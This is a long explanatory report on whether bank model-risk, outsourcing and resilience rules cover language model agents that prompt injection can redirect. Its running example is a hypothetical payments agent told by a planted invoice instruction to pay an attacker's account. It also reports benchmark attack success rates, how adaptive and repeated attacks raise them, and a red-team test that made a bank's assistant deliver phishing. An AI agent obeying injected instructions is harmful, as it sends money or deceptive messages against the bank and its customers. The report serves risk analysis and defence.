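# Bank model risk rules and language model agents that outside text can redirect

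## What do bank model rules cover, and how does a language model agent differ?

Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Banks use models to price loans, value securities and calculate how much capital they need, and in 2011 US regulators issued joint guidance on managing the risk from those models. A language model agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. An outsider can write text, for instance in an invoice, that makes such an agent act against the bank that runs it. Most of the bank rules that might cover this problem predate the use of such agents, and how far the rules apply to it is unsettled.

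### How supervision works

Banks must follow laws, which a legislature passes, and regulations, which an agency issues using powers that a law gives it. Supervisory guidance, a regulator's statement of sound practice, is not binding. Five US agencies agreed in 2018 that they do not take enforcement action based on guidance, according to *Agencies Issue Statement Reaffirming the Role of Supervisory Guidance* from the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance. The FDIC (2021), which insures US bank deposits, later made that statement part of its regulations. Guidance still matters in practice because banks can learn from it what their regulator considers good management.

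A US bank's supervisor depends mostly on its charter. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other insured state banks.

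Stoker (2026), in *The ABCs of Banking Law*, describes supervision as a continuous process that lasts from a bank's charter to its winding-up. Examiners, the officials who inspect banks, do much of this work, and the response to a fault depends on how serious it is. The mildest response is a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is stronger. It goes to the board of directors, and the bank must correct the problem. MRAs are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what an examiner objected to, but GAO found that the OCC had issued 17 MRAs about AI of all kinds between fiscal year 2020 and early 2025. Formal enforcement actions are stronger still, and include cease-and-desist orders, money penalties and, at the extreme, the loss of deposit insurance.

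A joint OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 has made the stronger steps harder to take. The OCC summarises it in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). An examiner may now issue an MRA only if the bank has broken a banking law or regulation, or has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts. The test for an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main grounds for an enforcement order, is stricter because the harm must have already happened or be likely. The agencies explained in the Federal Register (2026) that a weakness in computer security can meet these tests, depending on how severe and probable the harm is and whether other controls make up for the weakness. The Federal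 Reserve is not a party to the rule, but under its own principles it also directs examiners to put significant threats ahead of procedural and paperwork faults (*Supervision and Regulation Report*, 2026).

### Three families of rules

Model risk guidance exists because people rely on model outputs that are wrong. If a credit model puts the chance of default on a group of loans at 2 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, the bank charges too little interest on those loans and may not find out for years. SR 11-7, the US guidance of April 2011, was a response to losses of this sort. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gave two main causes of model risk: the model contains fundamental errors, or people use it wrongly or misunderstand its limits. The main remedy was validation, which checks whether a model works as intended and is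 fit for its use. Validators reviewed the design, monitored the model in service and compared its outputs with what later happened. The guidance also called for effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps most of this vocabulary but leaves out generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates".

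Outsourcing rules cover the risk that a supplier fails a bank, as when a payment processor goes bankrupt or a data firm leaks customer records. In the US this field is called third-party risk management, and its central text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and the other two banking agencies issued in 2023. The guidance starts from the principle that a bank remains as responsible for an activity it hands to a supplier as for one it performs itself. It covers the whole relationship, beginning with planning and the choice of supplier. A bank that follows it checks the supplier's finances, information security, legal compliance and record of handling incidents. The bank decides which activities are critical and checks their suppliers more thoroughly.

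Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep delivering its important services through a disruption and to recover. The typical failure is an outage, such as when a data centre floods or a software update goes wrong and customers cannot pay their rent. The same 2023 guidance has a passage on suppliers' resilience, which lists natural disasters, pandemics and attacks that swamp a system with traffic as examples of threats. It also recommends checking that a supplier's recovery plans set a time for restoring activities. Other jurisdictions have gone further, with whole regimes for operational resilience. UK banks must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the bank says it can accept. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since January 2025.

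### What an agent is, and why text can redirect it

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a "token") at a time. An agent runs that model in a loop. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist manipulation, describes the loop. The model starts with its operator's standing instructions, a user's request and a list of tools. At each turn it either calls a tool or writes a final answer. A tool call may change something in the world, and it always returns a result as text, such as a search result, an email or a reply from another computer system. Before its next turn, the model takes in that result along with all the earlier text.

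A credit model returns a number, and a person or another program decides what to do about it. A language model agent can act directly on what it reads, so its output can be a payment that has already left the bank. A credit model also typically takes fixed fields such as income and existing debt, while an agent takes free-form text that strangers can send.

That second difference makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. Redirecting an agent means using prompt injection to make it pursue an outsider's aim. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, not a password or access to the bank's systems.

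*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses an older attack to explain why a language model can't simply tell instructions from outside text. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Engineers can reliably prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command and which part is data, so that the database cannot run the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model offers no way to separate the two. It receives the operator's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one run of tokens, and it processes them all in the same way to predict the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind SQL injection has.

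Developers can train a model to rank its operator's instructions above anything a tool returns, label outside text as such, and filter it before the model reads it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, concludes that such measures reduce the risk without removing it. Some risk remains partly because the separation between instructions and outside text holds only most of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an attacker can use software to search for wording that gets through.

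An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would be useless. *RAISED* gives the example of a message telling the agent to enter a code from its inbox to confirm something. Such requests are common in business correspondence. A legitimate invoice, for example, includes instructions to pay a stated account within thirty days, with a stated reference, and the agent's job is to follow them. So the agent has to act on some requests and refuse others, and the right choice often depends on whether the sender has the authority to make the request, which the wording may not reveal.

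*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of this point on 8,400 emails. The emails came in two variants with the same professional body text, differing only in a single clause in which the sender asserted authority. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's filter for detecting injected text, scored 0.59 at telling the variants apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That score supports only limited conclusions, because the filter was trained on cruder wording and the score measures how well it sorts emails, not how often an agent would obey one. The usual measure of how often agents obey is the attack success rate, the share of attempted prompt injections that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. It varies a good deal with the agent and the test.

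### What prompt injection is not

Several other AI problems at banks resemble this one, and rules that deal with them may do nothing about it.

An agent can make errors, such as reading $1,500 as $15,000 or producing an account number that does not exist. GAO discusses "hallucinations", which are false but convincing outputs. A large bank told GAO that they are a key reason banks don't use generative AI for work that needs great accuracy. Nobody is trying to cause these errors, and a bank can estimate how often they happen by running the agent on past cases. But an attacker writes a prompt injection deliberately, and will look for a case where the agent fails and then send it again.

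Staff can also misuse an agent. An employee might tell it to pay a friend, or use it for a job nobody approved. The bad instruction then comes from inside the bank, through the channel the agent is supposed to obey, and the remedies are those banks already use for staff misconduct.

Criminals can also use AI agents to write convincing emails to a bank's staff or look for weaknesses in its network, even if the bank has never deployed an agent itself. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October 2026 that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wanted regulators to scrap their new limits on examiner criticism, arguing that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

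Prompt injection is probably most similar to the fake invoice that fools a human clerk. A plausible note about a change of bank details might fool either a clerk or an agent. But with prompt injection, an attacker can also address the agent directly and hide the text from people. In David C's example, a job applicant puts invisible instructions in a CV for the recruiter's software.

### A payments agent and three questions

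A hypothetical bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on an outside company's model. It reads supplier emails and invoices, looks up accounts, and releases payments of up to $10,000 without approval. An invoice then arrives containing an instruction for the agent to pay a different account.

In a successful attack, the agent opens the invoice with one of its tools, which places the invoice's text alongside the operator's instructions in the model's input. On its next turn, the model calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The payment system carries out the request because it comes from an authorised user and the sum is under the limit. Nothing has broken down, since the model is running, its vendor has met the contract, and the log shows a routine payment. The bank may not learn of the problem until the real supplier asks about the missing payment.

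David C's rule of thumb for estimating the possible damage is to imagine handing the attacker the agent's tools. With this agent's tools, the attacker could look up accounts and send up to $10,000 at a time. If ordinary software outside the model enforces that limit, no wording in an invoice can raise it. But the limit applies to each payment, not the total, so a hundred redirected payments could cost the bank as much as $1 million.

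Three questions bring out whether a given set of rules deals with this agent:

1. **Does it cover the agent?** This turns on definitions. The outsourcing guidance applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, so the contract for the model falls within it easily. A payments agent fits much less comfortably under a definition built around quantitative estimates.
2. **Would its procedures find the weakness?** A bank can carry out every step that a rule describes and still miss the problem, if those steps consist of, say, comparing forecasts with results or reading a supplier's recovery plan. Somebody has to test what the agent does with hostile text.
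3. **Can anyone enforce it?** A bank that breaks a regulation risks an order or a penalty. A bank that departs from guidance risks neither on that ground alone. And an OCC or FDIC examiner who thinks the payments agent is unsafe must now connect it to material financial harm, or to a breach of law, before the bank has to do anything about it.

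## How easily can outside text redirect current agents?

Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.1 followed an attacker's instruction about once in a thousand attempts on one test and more than half the time on another. Both results come from the model's *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic published with it. The two tests used different attackers, tasks and safeguards, so neither figure gives the chance that a particular bank's agent will follow an attacker's instruction in a particular invoice.

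Developers also define a successful attack differently. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the model follows the injected instruction. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker has to extract sensitive information from a conversation they haven't seen, using text that works on many different conversations. This is harder, so it should produce lower success rates against the same model. Google also makes its attacks as strong as it can, because weak ones are a poor test of how susceptible a system is.

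### What developers report for current models

One benchmark, or standard set of test cases, allows some comparison between developers. The security company Gray Swan built it with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the last two are government bodies that test AI models). The attacks came from public red-teaming competitions, in which participants attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another. The benchmark's 37 scenarios test whether an agent can be led into irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment.

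On this benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 and 1.0% for an attacker who gets 15 attempts. The rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are higher, at 0.4% and 4.8%. Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attackers succeed against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% succeed against most of the others.

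Fable 5.1's rate over 15 attempts varied with the type of work. It was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer screen as a person would, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it worked through software tools. The hypothetical payments agent reads invoices and sends money through tools, so the 0.0% rate is the closest match, which is encouraging. If a bank had the agent click through its payment screens instead, the 4.1% rate would be more relevant.

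The comparison between developers is less precise than the decimal places imply. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, but tested rivals through their public services, which may include such protections. This could favor the rivals. Anthropic reports only models that the attackers never targeted, because attackers tailor their text to the model they are attacking. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that no score measures how well a model resists attacks written for it.

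Scores also change when the benchmark changes. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate over 15 attempts as 2.0%. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%.

OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the operator's instructions, from indirect ones, in which the instruction arrives inside a web page, an email or a file. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported on an August 2026 update in which direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, two related models. For OpenAI's next model, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness against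 direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, so indirect attacks still succeeded about 2.9% of the time. Only the indirect figure is relevant to the payments agent, because the invoice reaches the model through a tool.

OpenAI's figure of about 3% per attempt is consistent with the 24% to 53% that most non-Claude models show over 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, that range would correspond to about 1.8% to 4.9% per attempt. The two sets of tests differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but several percent per attempt seems a reasonable working figure for a leading model outside the Claude family.

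Newer models are mostly harder to redirect, sometimes by a wide margin. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that one automated attack in an email test succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. But progress isn't steady. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula concluded in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline.

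Models also change quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. It reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, although Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A bank that approved its payments agent based on September's figures may be running a different model by Christmas, and the old rates may not apply to it.

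### How much depends on the attacker

The Gray Swan benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that such sets can give "a false sense of security", since a model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. Its card therefore includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its attempts. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models as targets, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

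The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic added a second check that can block a dangerous action. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the browser attacker had 10.

| Test | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
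|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

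The most striking results are for Opus 5, where the first attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 would have looked fairly robust from the first figure alone. Defences tend to do worse once attackers adapt to them, a pattern that SecurityBrief UK also noted in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

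Fable 5.1's coding results are harder to interpret because Fable 5.1 did not produce most of them. Anthropic runs a filter that flags requests related to hacking and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid answer. In the stronger test, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests in that test and obeyed none of the injections.

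That is a good result for the new model, but the filter selected which requests reached Fable 5.1, so they weren't a random sample. Anthropic's customers also get the combined system, so the older model may answer some of their requests. In the Gray Swan benchmark, it answered fewer than 10% of tool-use requests. A payments agent would therefore probably be switched to the older model less often than a coding agent is, though a bank would still want to know when that happens.

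Anthropic calls its Shade tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every try. Both points are fair, but they apply only partly to the payments agent. An outsider can't read the hypothetical bank's instructions to its agent, but can buy access to the same model and practise on a homemade copy of the agent. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can also write from an address the bank expects to send invoices, which may lower the risk of detection.

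### Tests that resemble bank work

AgentDojo, a public benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, has the setup closest to that of the payments agent. It puts an agent into simulated settings, including a bank account with tools for reading files, looking up transactions and sending money. The agent gets an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, but something it reads while doing the job contains an injected instruction, such as to send money to someone else. Code then checks the simulated account to see whether the agent finished its job and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Checking both keeps an agent from scoring well by refusing to pay anything.

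The 2024 scores are for models that developers have long since replaced. VentureBeat, comparing what four developers disclose, cites a more recent AgentDojo result for two of Meta's guardrails, the Prompt Guard 2 filter and a program that audits the agent's behaviour. Together they cut the attack success rate across AgentDojo's 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat objects that this result grades the guardrails on a public benchmark and is little evidence of how a model would perform in a setting that a security team would recognise. The rates are also averages across every simulated workplace, so those for the banking tasks alone could be higher or lower.

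A tenfold reduction is worth having, but whether 1.75% is low enough depends on how many tries the attacker gets. At that rate, 40 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. AgentDojo's tasks are public, so developers can tune a defence to them, and attacks from a fixed set don't adapt to the defence. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 relies on Gray Swan's tests and an internal browser test instead of AgentDojo.

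Finance-specific tests are only starting to appear. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes a benchmark, run by the security company, that includes financial work. The tasks are long and imitate real office jobs, and one is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. An attack succeeds if it achieves something a security team would worry about, such as stealing data, installing ransomware or manipulating a system without authority. PromptArmor adapts its attacks from ones it has found in the real world.

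PromptArmor says that FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. A company that works on AI security has an interest in finding such failures, and one success doesn't imply a high success rate. Still, if the claim is right, every earlier test would have put the model's attack success rate at zero, and a bank that concluded from those tests that nothing could redirect the model would have been wrong. The possible damage also depends on what the agent can do. If an attacker redirects a bond analyst's agent, a person may still read its recommendation before anyone trades, whereas a payments agent sends the money itself.

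### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker who fails once can send another invoice. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5% and k = 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. An attacker who sent the payments agent 200 such invoices would, on average, get one payment of up to $10,000. At the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, the chance falls to about 18%. At 3%, near OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks, it is about 78% with only 50 invoices.

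Measured success rates are often well below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives them for its successor, Opus 4.6, at one and 200. We can also compare the formula with Anthropic's coding tests using the first Shade attacker, if we treat the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack as the observed chance of success.

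| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

The main reason is probably that scenarios differ. If half the scenarios in a test are impossible to breach and attacks on the other half succeed 1% of the time, the average rate is 0.5%, the same as in the first calculation. But 200 attempts at a scenario in the vulnerable half succeed at least once about 87% of the time, and attempts at the other half never succeed, so the overall figure is about 43% instead of 63%. For the same average rate, variation between scenarios always makes the result lower than the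 formula gives. This shouldn't reassure a bank much, because the bank has one payments agent and doesn't know in advance which half that agent belongs to.

Attempts can also be near copies of each other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of attacks from a testing exercise may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. An agent that resists one attack will probably resist most rewordings of it, so a tester who counts 200 rewordings as 200 independent attempts will think the agent safer than it is.

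Other effects raise the risk. Attackers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. Wording that works once will probably work again. Anthropic's card gives the example of a single email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that summarises it. For the payments agent, the formula gives only the chance that a first redirected payment goes through. More could follow quickly if the attacker resends the successful invoice under other invoice numbers, and the expected loss would then depend mostly on how long the bank takes to notice.

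Detection helps the bank if somebody is looking. Two hundred unusual invoices from one supplier in a week would stand out, and a bank that blocked the sender after the fifth would cut the number of attempts, k, from 200 to 5. At p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one succeeds would then be about 2.5%. But a failed injection may leave little trace, since the agent just pays the right account. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many suppliers and months.

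### Whether anyone expects to remove the weakness

David C, at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete cure. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. SecurityWeek reported that Google DeepMind doesn't claim its training against attacks will stop every adaptive attack. Anthropic had reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

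The developers' agreement with the government's experts is more persuasive because they have a commercial reason to say the opposite. Outside critics have been blunter. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

That was in August 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. The strongest evidence that agents can resist redirection is Opus 5's result in web browsing, where Anthropic recorded no successful attack in 129 scenarios with the model running in its own software. The Decoder's headline suggested that this might solve the problem for browsers. In the September test of 110 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded with the full safeguards on, but the attacker got through in seven scenarios with them off. So at least part of the protection came from software around the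 model, and a bank that builds its own agent on the same model would have to supply that part itself. Some developers are concentrating on that surrounding software. Microsoft's FIDES system, for example, controls how information flows through an agent.

Even if no attack succeeds in 129 independent scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. Anthropic's browser tests are weak evidence that they will, because testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, before trying them on newer ones. An attacker with a financial motive would develop attacks against the model the bank uses.

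## What agents do banks use, and what do they disclose about them?

Customers Bank, a US regional bank with $25.9 billion in assets, announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI in April 2026. OpenAI's engineers are to work inside the bank and build agents for lending, deposits and payments over six to 12 months. Zirahn, a vendor, wrote on its blog that this was the most ambitious use of agents that any regulated US bank had announced.

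A payments agent could be a lot like the hypothetical bank's. How much an outsider could do with it depends on what it reads, what it can do, whether a person approves its actions and whose model it runs on. Only the last of these is clear from Zirahn's account of the deal, which leaves out whether the agents will release money themselves or prepare payments for an employee to approve. An outsider would most want to know this, because in OpenAI's own tests its models followed injected instructions in about 3% of indirect attacks.

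### What banks say they have deployed

The number of agents at Customers Bank is also unclear. Its chief executive, Sam Sidhu, said that employees had built more than 500 agents and custom AI models, about two dozen of them in the previous two weeks. Zirahn first reports this as the number built, then makes the much stronger claim that more than 500 agents are "in production". The first claim is safer to rely on, because a custom model might only help one employee draft letters, and some of the 500 may never have gone into regular use. Even so, at two dozen every two weeks, employees would build about 600 a year, and somebody at the bank would have to keep track of which ones read text from outside.

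The bank's targets suggest how much time it will leave for human checks. It expects to close commercial loans in about seven days instead of 30 to 45, and to open commercial accounts in 20 minutes instead of a full day. A loan officer would have plenty of time in seven days to read the documents an agent relied on, while 20 minutes is tighter but still long enough for a person to approve the result.

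Regulators may know more than the public does about Customers Bank's deal with OpenAI. Since August 2024, the bank has operated under a written agreement with the Federal Reserve over weaknesses in its risk management and anti-money-laundering controls, which the Federal Reserve tied to the bank's digital asset business. The agreement requires the bank to give 30 days' written notice before any new strategic initiative. Zirahn argues that the OpenAI deal is plainly such an initiative, but there is no public record of whether the bank gave notice or how the Federal Reserve responded. Zirahn does not accuse the bank of wrongdoing, and Sidhu says it spent the previous year building the governance it needed to use AI at scale.

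Larger banks have described their agents in more general terms. At its 2026 investor day, Citi said that the investment team in its wealth business was applying agentic AI directly to the bank's proprietary material. Outsiders have few ways to influence an agent that reads only what the bank's own staff have written. But investment work usually draws on news, company filings and other firms' research too, and an agent that reads those is more exposed. JPMorganChase's *Annual Report 2025* advertises a first-place ranking for overall AI capabilities, which has little bearing on whether any of the bank's agents can act without approval.

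The German bank Scalable Capital has been more specific. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank opened its investment platform to outside AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, in August 2026. Customers can use these assistants to analyse their portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. An outsider can infer from this description that a redirected assistant could, for example, propose a bad trade or misdescribe a portfolio, but could not send the customer's cash to a stranger.

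Scalable Capital had a reason to be clear, since its customers choose the assistant and need to know its limits. A bank that automates its back office has no customers who need this information. Its suppliers don't need to know that an agent reads their invoices, and the bank may reasonably prefer that they not know.

### How widely banks use agents

About a third of financial services companies reported using generative AI in January 2025, up from 21% a year earlier, according to a survey cited in S&P Global's *AI and banking leaders will soon pull away from the pack*. The average for other sectors was 27%. Banks were mainly trying generative AI on internal, lower-risk work, such as creating artificial data for testing, and those experimenting with agents were similarly cautious.

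These figures are a limited guide to banks' use of agents in late 2026. They are almost two years old and cover financial companies of all kinds. They also count any use of generative AI, so a bank whose staff use a chatbot to summarise meetings would count the same as one whose agent pays suppliers.

The OCC published its spring 2026 report on risks to the banking system on 7 May, according to Orrick's *OCC highlights AI as both cyber threat and defensive tool* (2026). Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the OCC found banks were taking a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, generally with guardrails and with people involved in the work. Most uses aimed to raise productivity or improve customer service, but the OCC said that banks might extend these tools to "material financial decisions".

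This is the OCC's overall judgement, not a count of agents. The OCC can examine the banks it supervises, so its judgement is stronger evidence than a bank's advertising. But "generally" allows for exceptions, and the hypothetical payments agent would be one. A bank might not regard any one of that agent's unapproved payments as a material financial decision, even if together they added up to a large sum.

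The OCC lists poor explainability, data privacy, data poisoning and cybersecurity threats among the difficulties with advanced AI. Prompt injection presumably belongs under cybersecurity threats, which is broad enough to cover almost any attack. Prompt injection is not a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.

### What JPMorganChase warns investors about

Companies listed in the US file an annual report called a 10-K, which includes the main risks to their business. JPMorganChase's filing for 2025 was the bank's first to list AI as a separate risk factor, according to WatersTechnology's *AI won’t stay in its risk category*. The new entry covers failures and errors in AI systems, attacks on those systems, criminals' use of AI, changing laws, competitors that adopt AI faster, and AI agents that come between the bank and its customers.

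The passage on attacks comes closest to describing prompt injection. According to it, the bank could face more "cyber attacks, system manipulation, or data loss" if its AI systems, "particularly agentic systems", lack safeguards that keep them from reaching sensitive data or resources and taking actions. Redirecting an agent is a kind of system manipulation, so the passage can be read as including prompt injection, but the entry never mentions prompt injection or outside text. A reader who didn't already know about prompt injection would not learn from the entry that an invoice could be the means of attack.

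The safeguard it describes also suits some agents better than others. A bank can keep a research assistant away from the payment system altogether, but the payments agent needs access to send money, so the bank can only restrict how much the agent sends, to whom and with whose approval.

Other entries in the filing cover related risks. The entry on cyber attacks mentions that criminals might use AI, for instance to write more convincing phishing messages, and lists many defences the bank has to keep improving, including access control, repair of software flaws and vendor oversight. The entry on models covers estimates that turn out wrong because past trends don't continue or the data contain errors. Another covers the bank's management of its suppliers. All of these are relevant to the payments agent, since it runs on a supplier's model and an attacker could use it to steal, but none of them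 describes how outside text can redirect it.

Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, faced the same problem of categories at the annual meeting on 19 May. According to WatersTechnology, he was asked whether AI and other digital tools had made operational risk the bank's greatest threat. He replied that the greatest threat was cyber, and that the answer was yes if cyber counted as operational risk. The category matters if it decides which team examines an agent. A model validation team would naturally look for poor estimates, and a security team for intruders. When text in an invoice redirects the payments agent, there may be no estimate to check, and no one has broken into the bank's network.

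Risk factors are weak evidence of what a bank does in practice. Companies write them to warn investors about what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A warning of "system manipulation" doesn't show whether anyone has manipulated a system or whether the bank has tested for the problem.

Test results would be much more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI publish attack success rates for their models, but no bank appears to publish the equivalent for the agents it runs, so an investor can compare two model developers on prompt injection more easily than two banks. Banks have a reason to withhold these rates, since a poor score could attract attackers, but developers face the same risk and still publish theirs, without the text of the attacks. A bank could also disclose less sensitive information, such as whether it tests its agents with hostile text before putting them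 into service, and who does the testing.

### Has anyone redirected a bank's agent?

The clearest public case is a security test. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that their company, Blue41, redirected the AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, so that it could deliver a convincing phishing message to a customer. Blue41 says it helped the bank secure the assistant. The company sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The test shows that an attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

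The bunq test targeted the customer, so having a person approve each payment, the natural defence for a payments agent, may not be enough. The assistant didn't need the power to move money, because a customer who trusted a message inside the bank's own app might act on it. An assistant that can only answer questions is less dangerous than a payments agent, but it can still be used to harm customers.

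Vissers and Van hamme expect the same weakness in other financial assistants besides bunq's, wherever they process customer records, documents or messages that the bank can't fully trust. The developers' own test results are consistent with this, but one case isn't enough to establish how common the problem is among banks.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal redirecting a bank's own agent and stealing money. People discussing "rogue" agents sometimes cite other kinds of incident. Hong mentions agents that gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service. Hong also describes a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which criminals allegedly used three open-source agents of their own to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

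The lack of confirmed thefts is somewhat reassuring, because if attacks on banks' agents were easy and profitable, some would probably have come to light by now. But there may have been little to steal, if few banks yet let an agent send money unsupervised. A bank that discovers a redirected payment may also record it as ordinary invoice fraud.

The bank usually wouldn't have to tell the public either. US-listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider them important. A hundred redirected payments of $10,000 would total $1 million. JPMorganChase earned that much about every nine minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when it earned $15.3 billion, so the payments would be unlikely to count as material on size alone. Any criticism of the bank by an examiner over them would normally be confidential too.

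### Why banks are shutting out customers' agents

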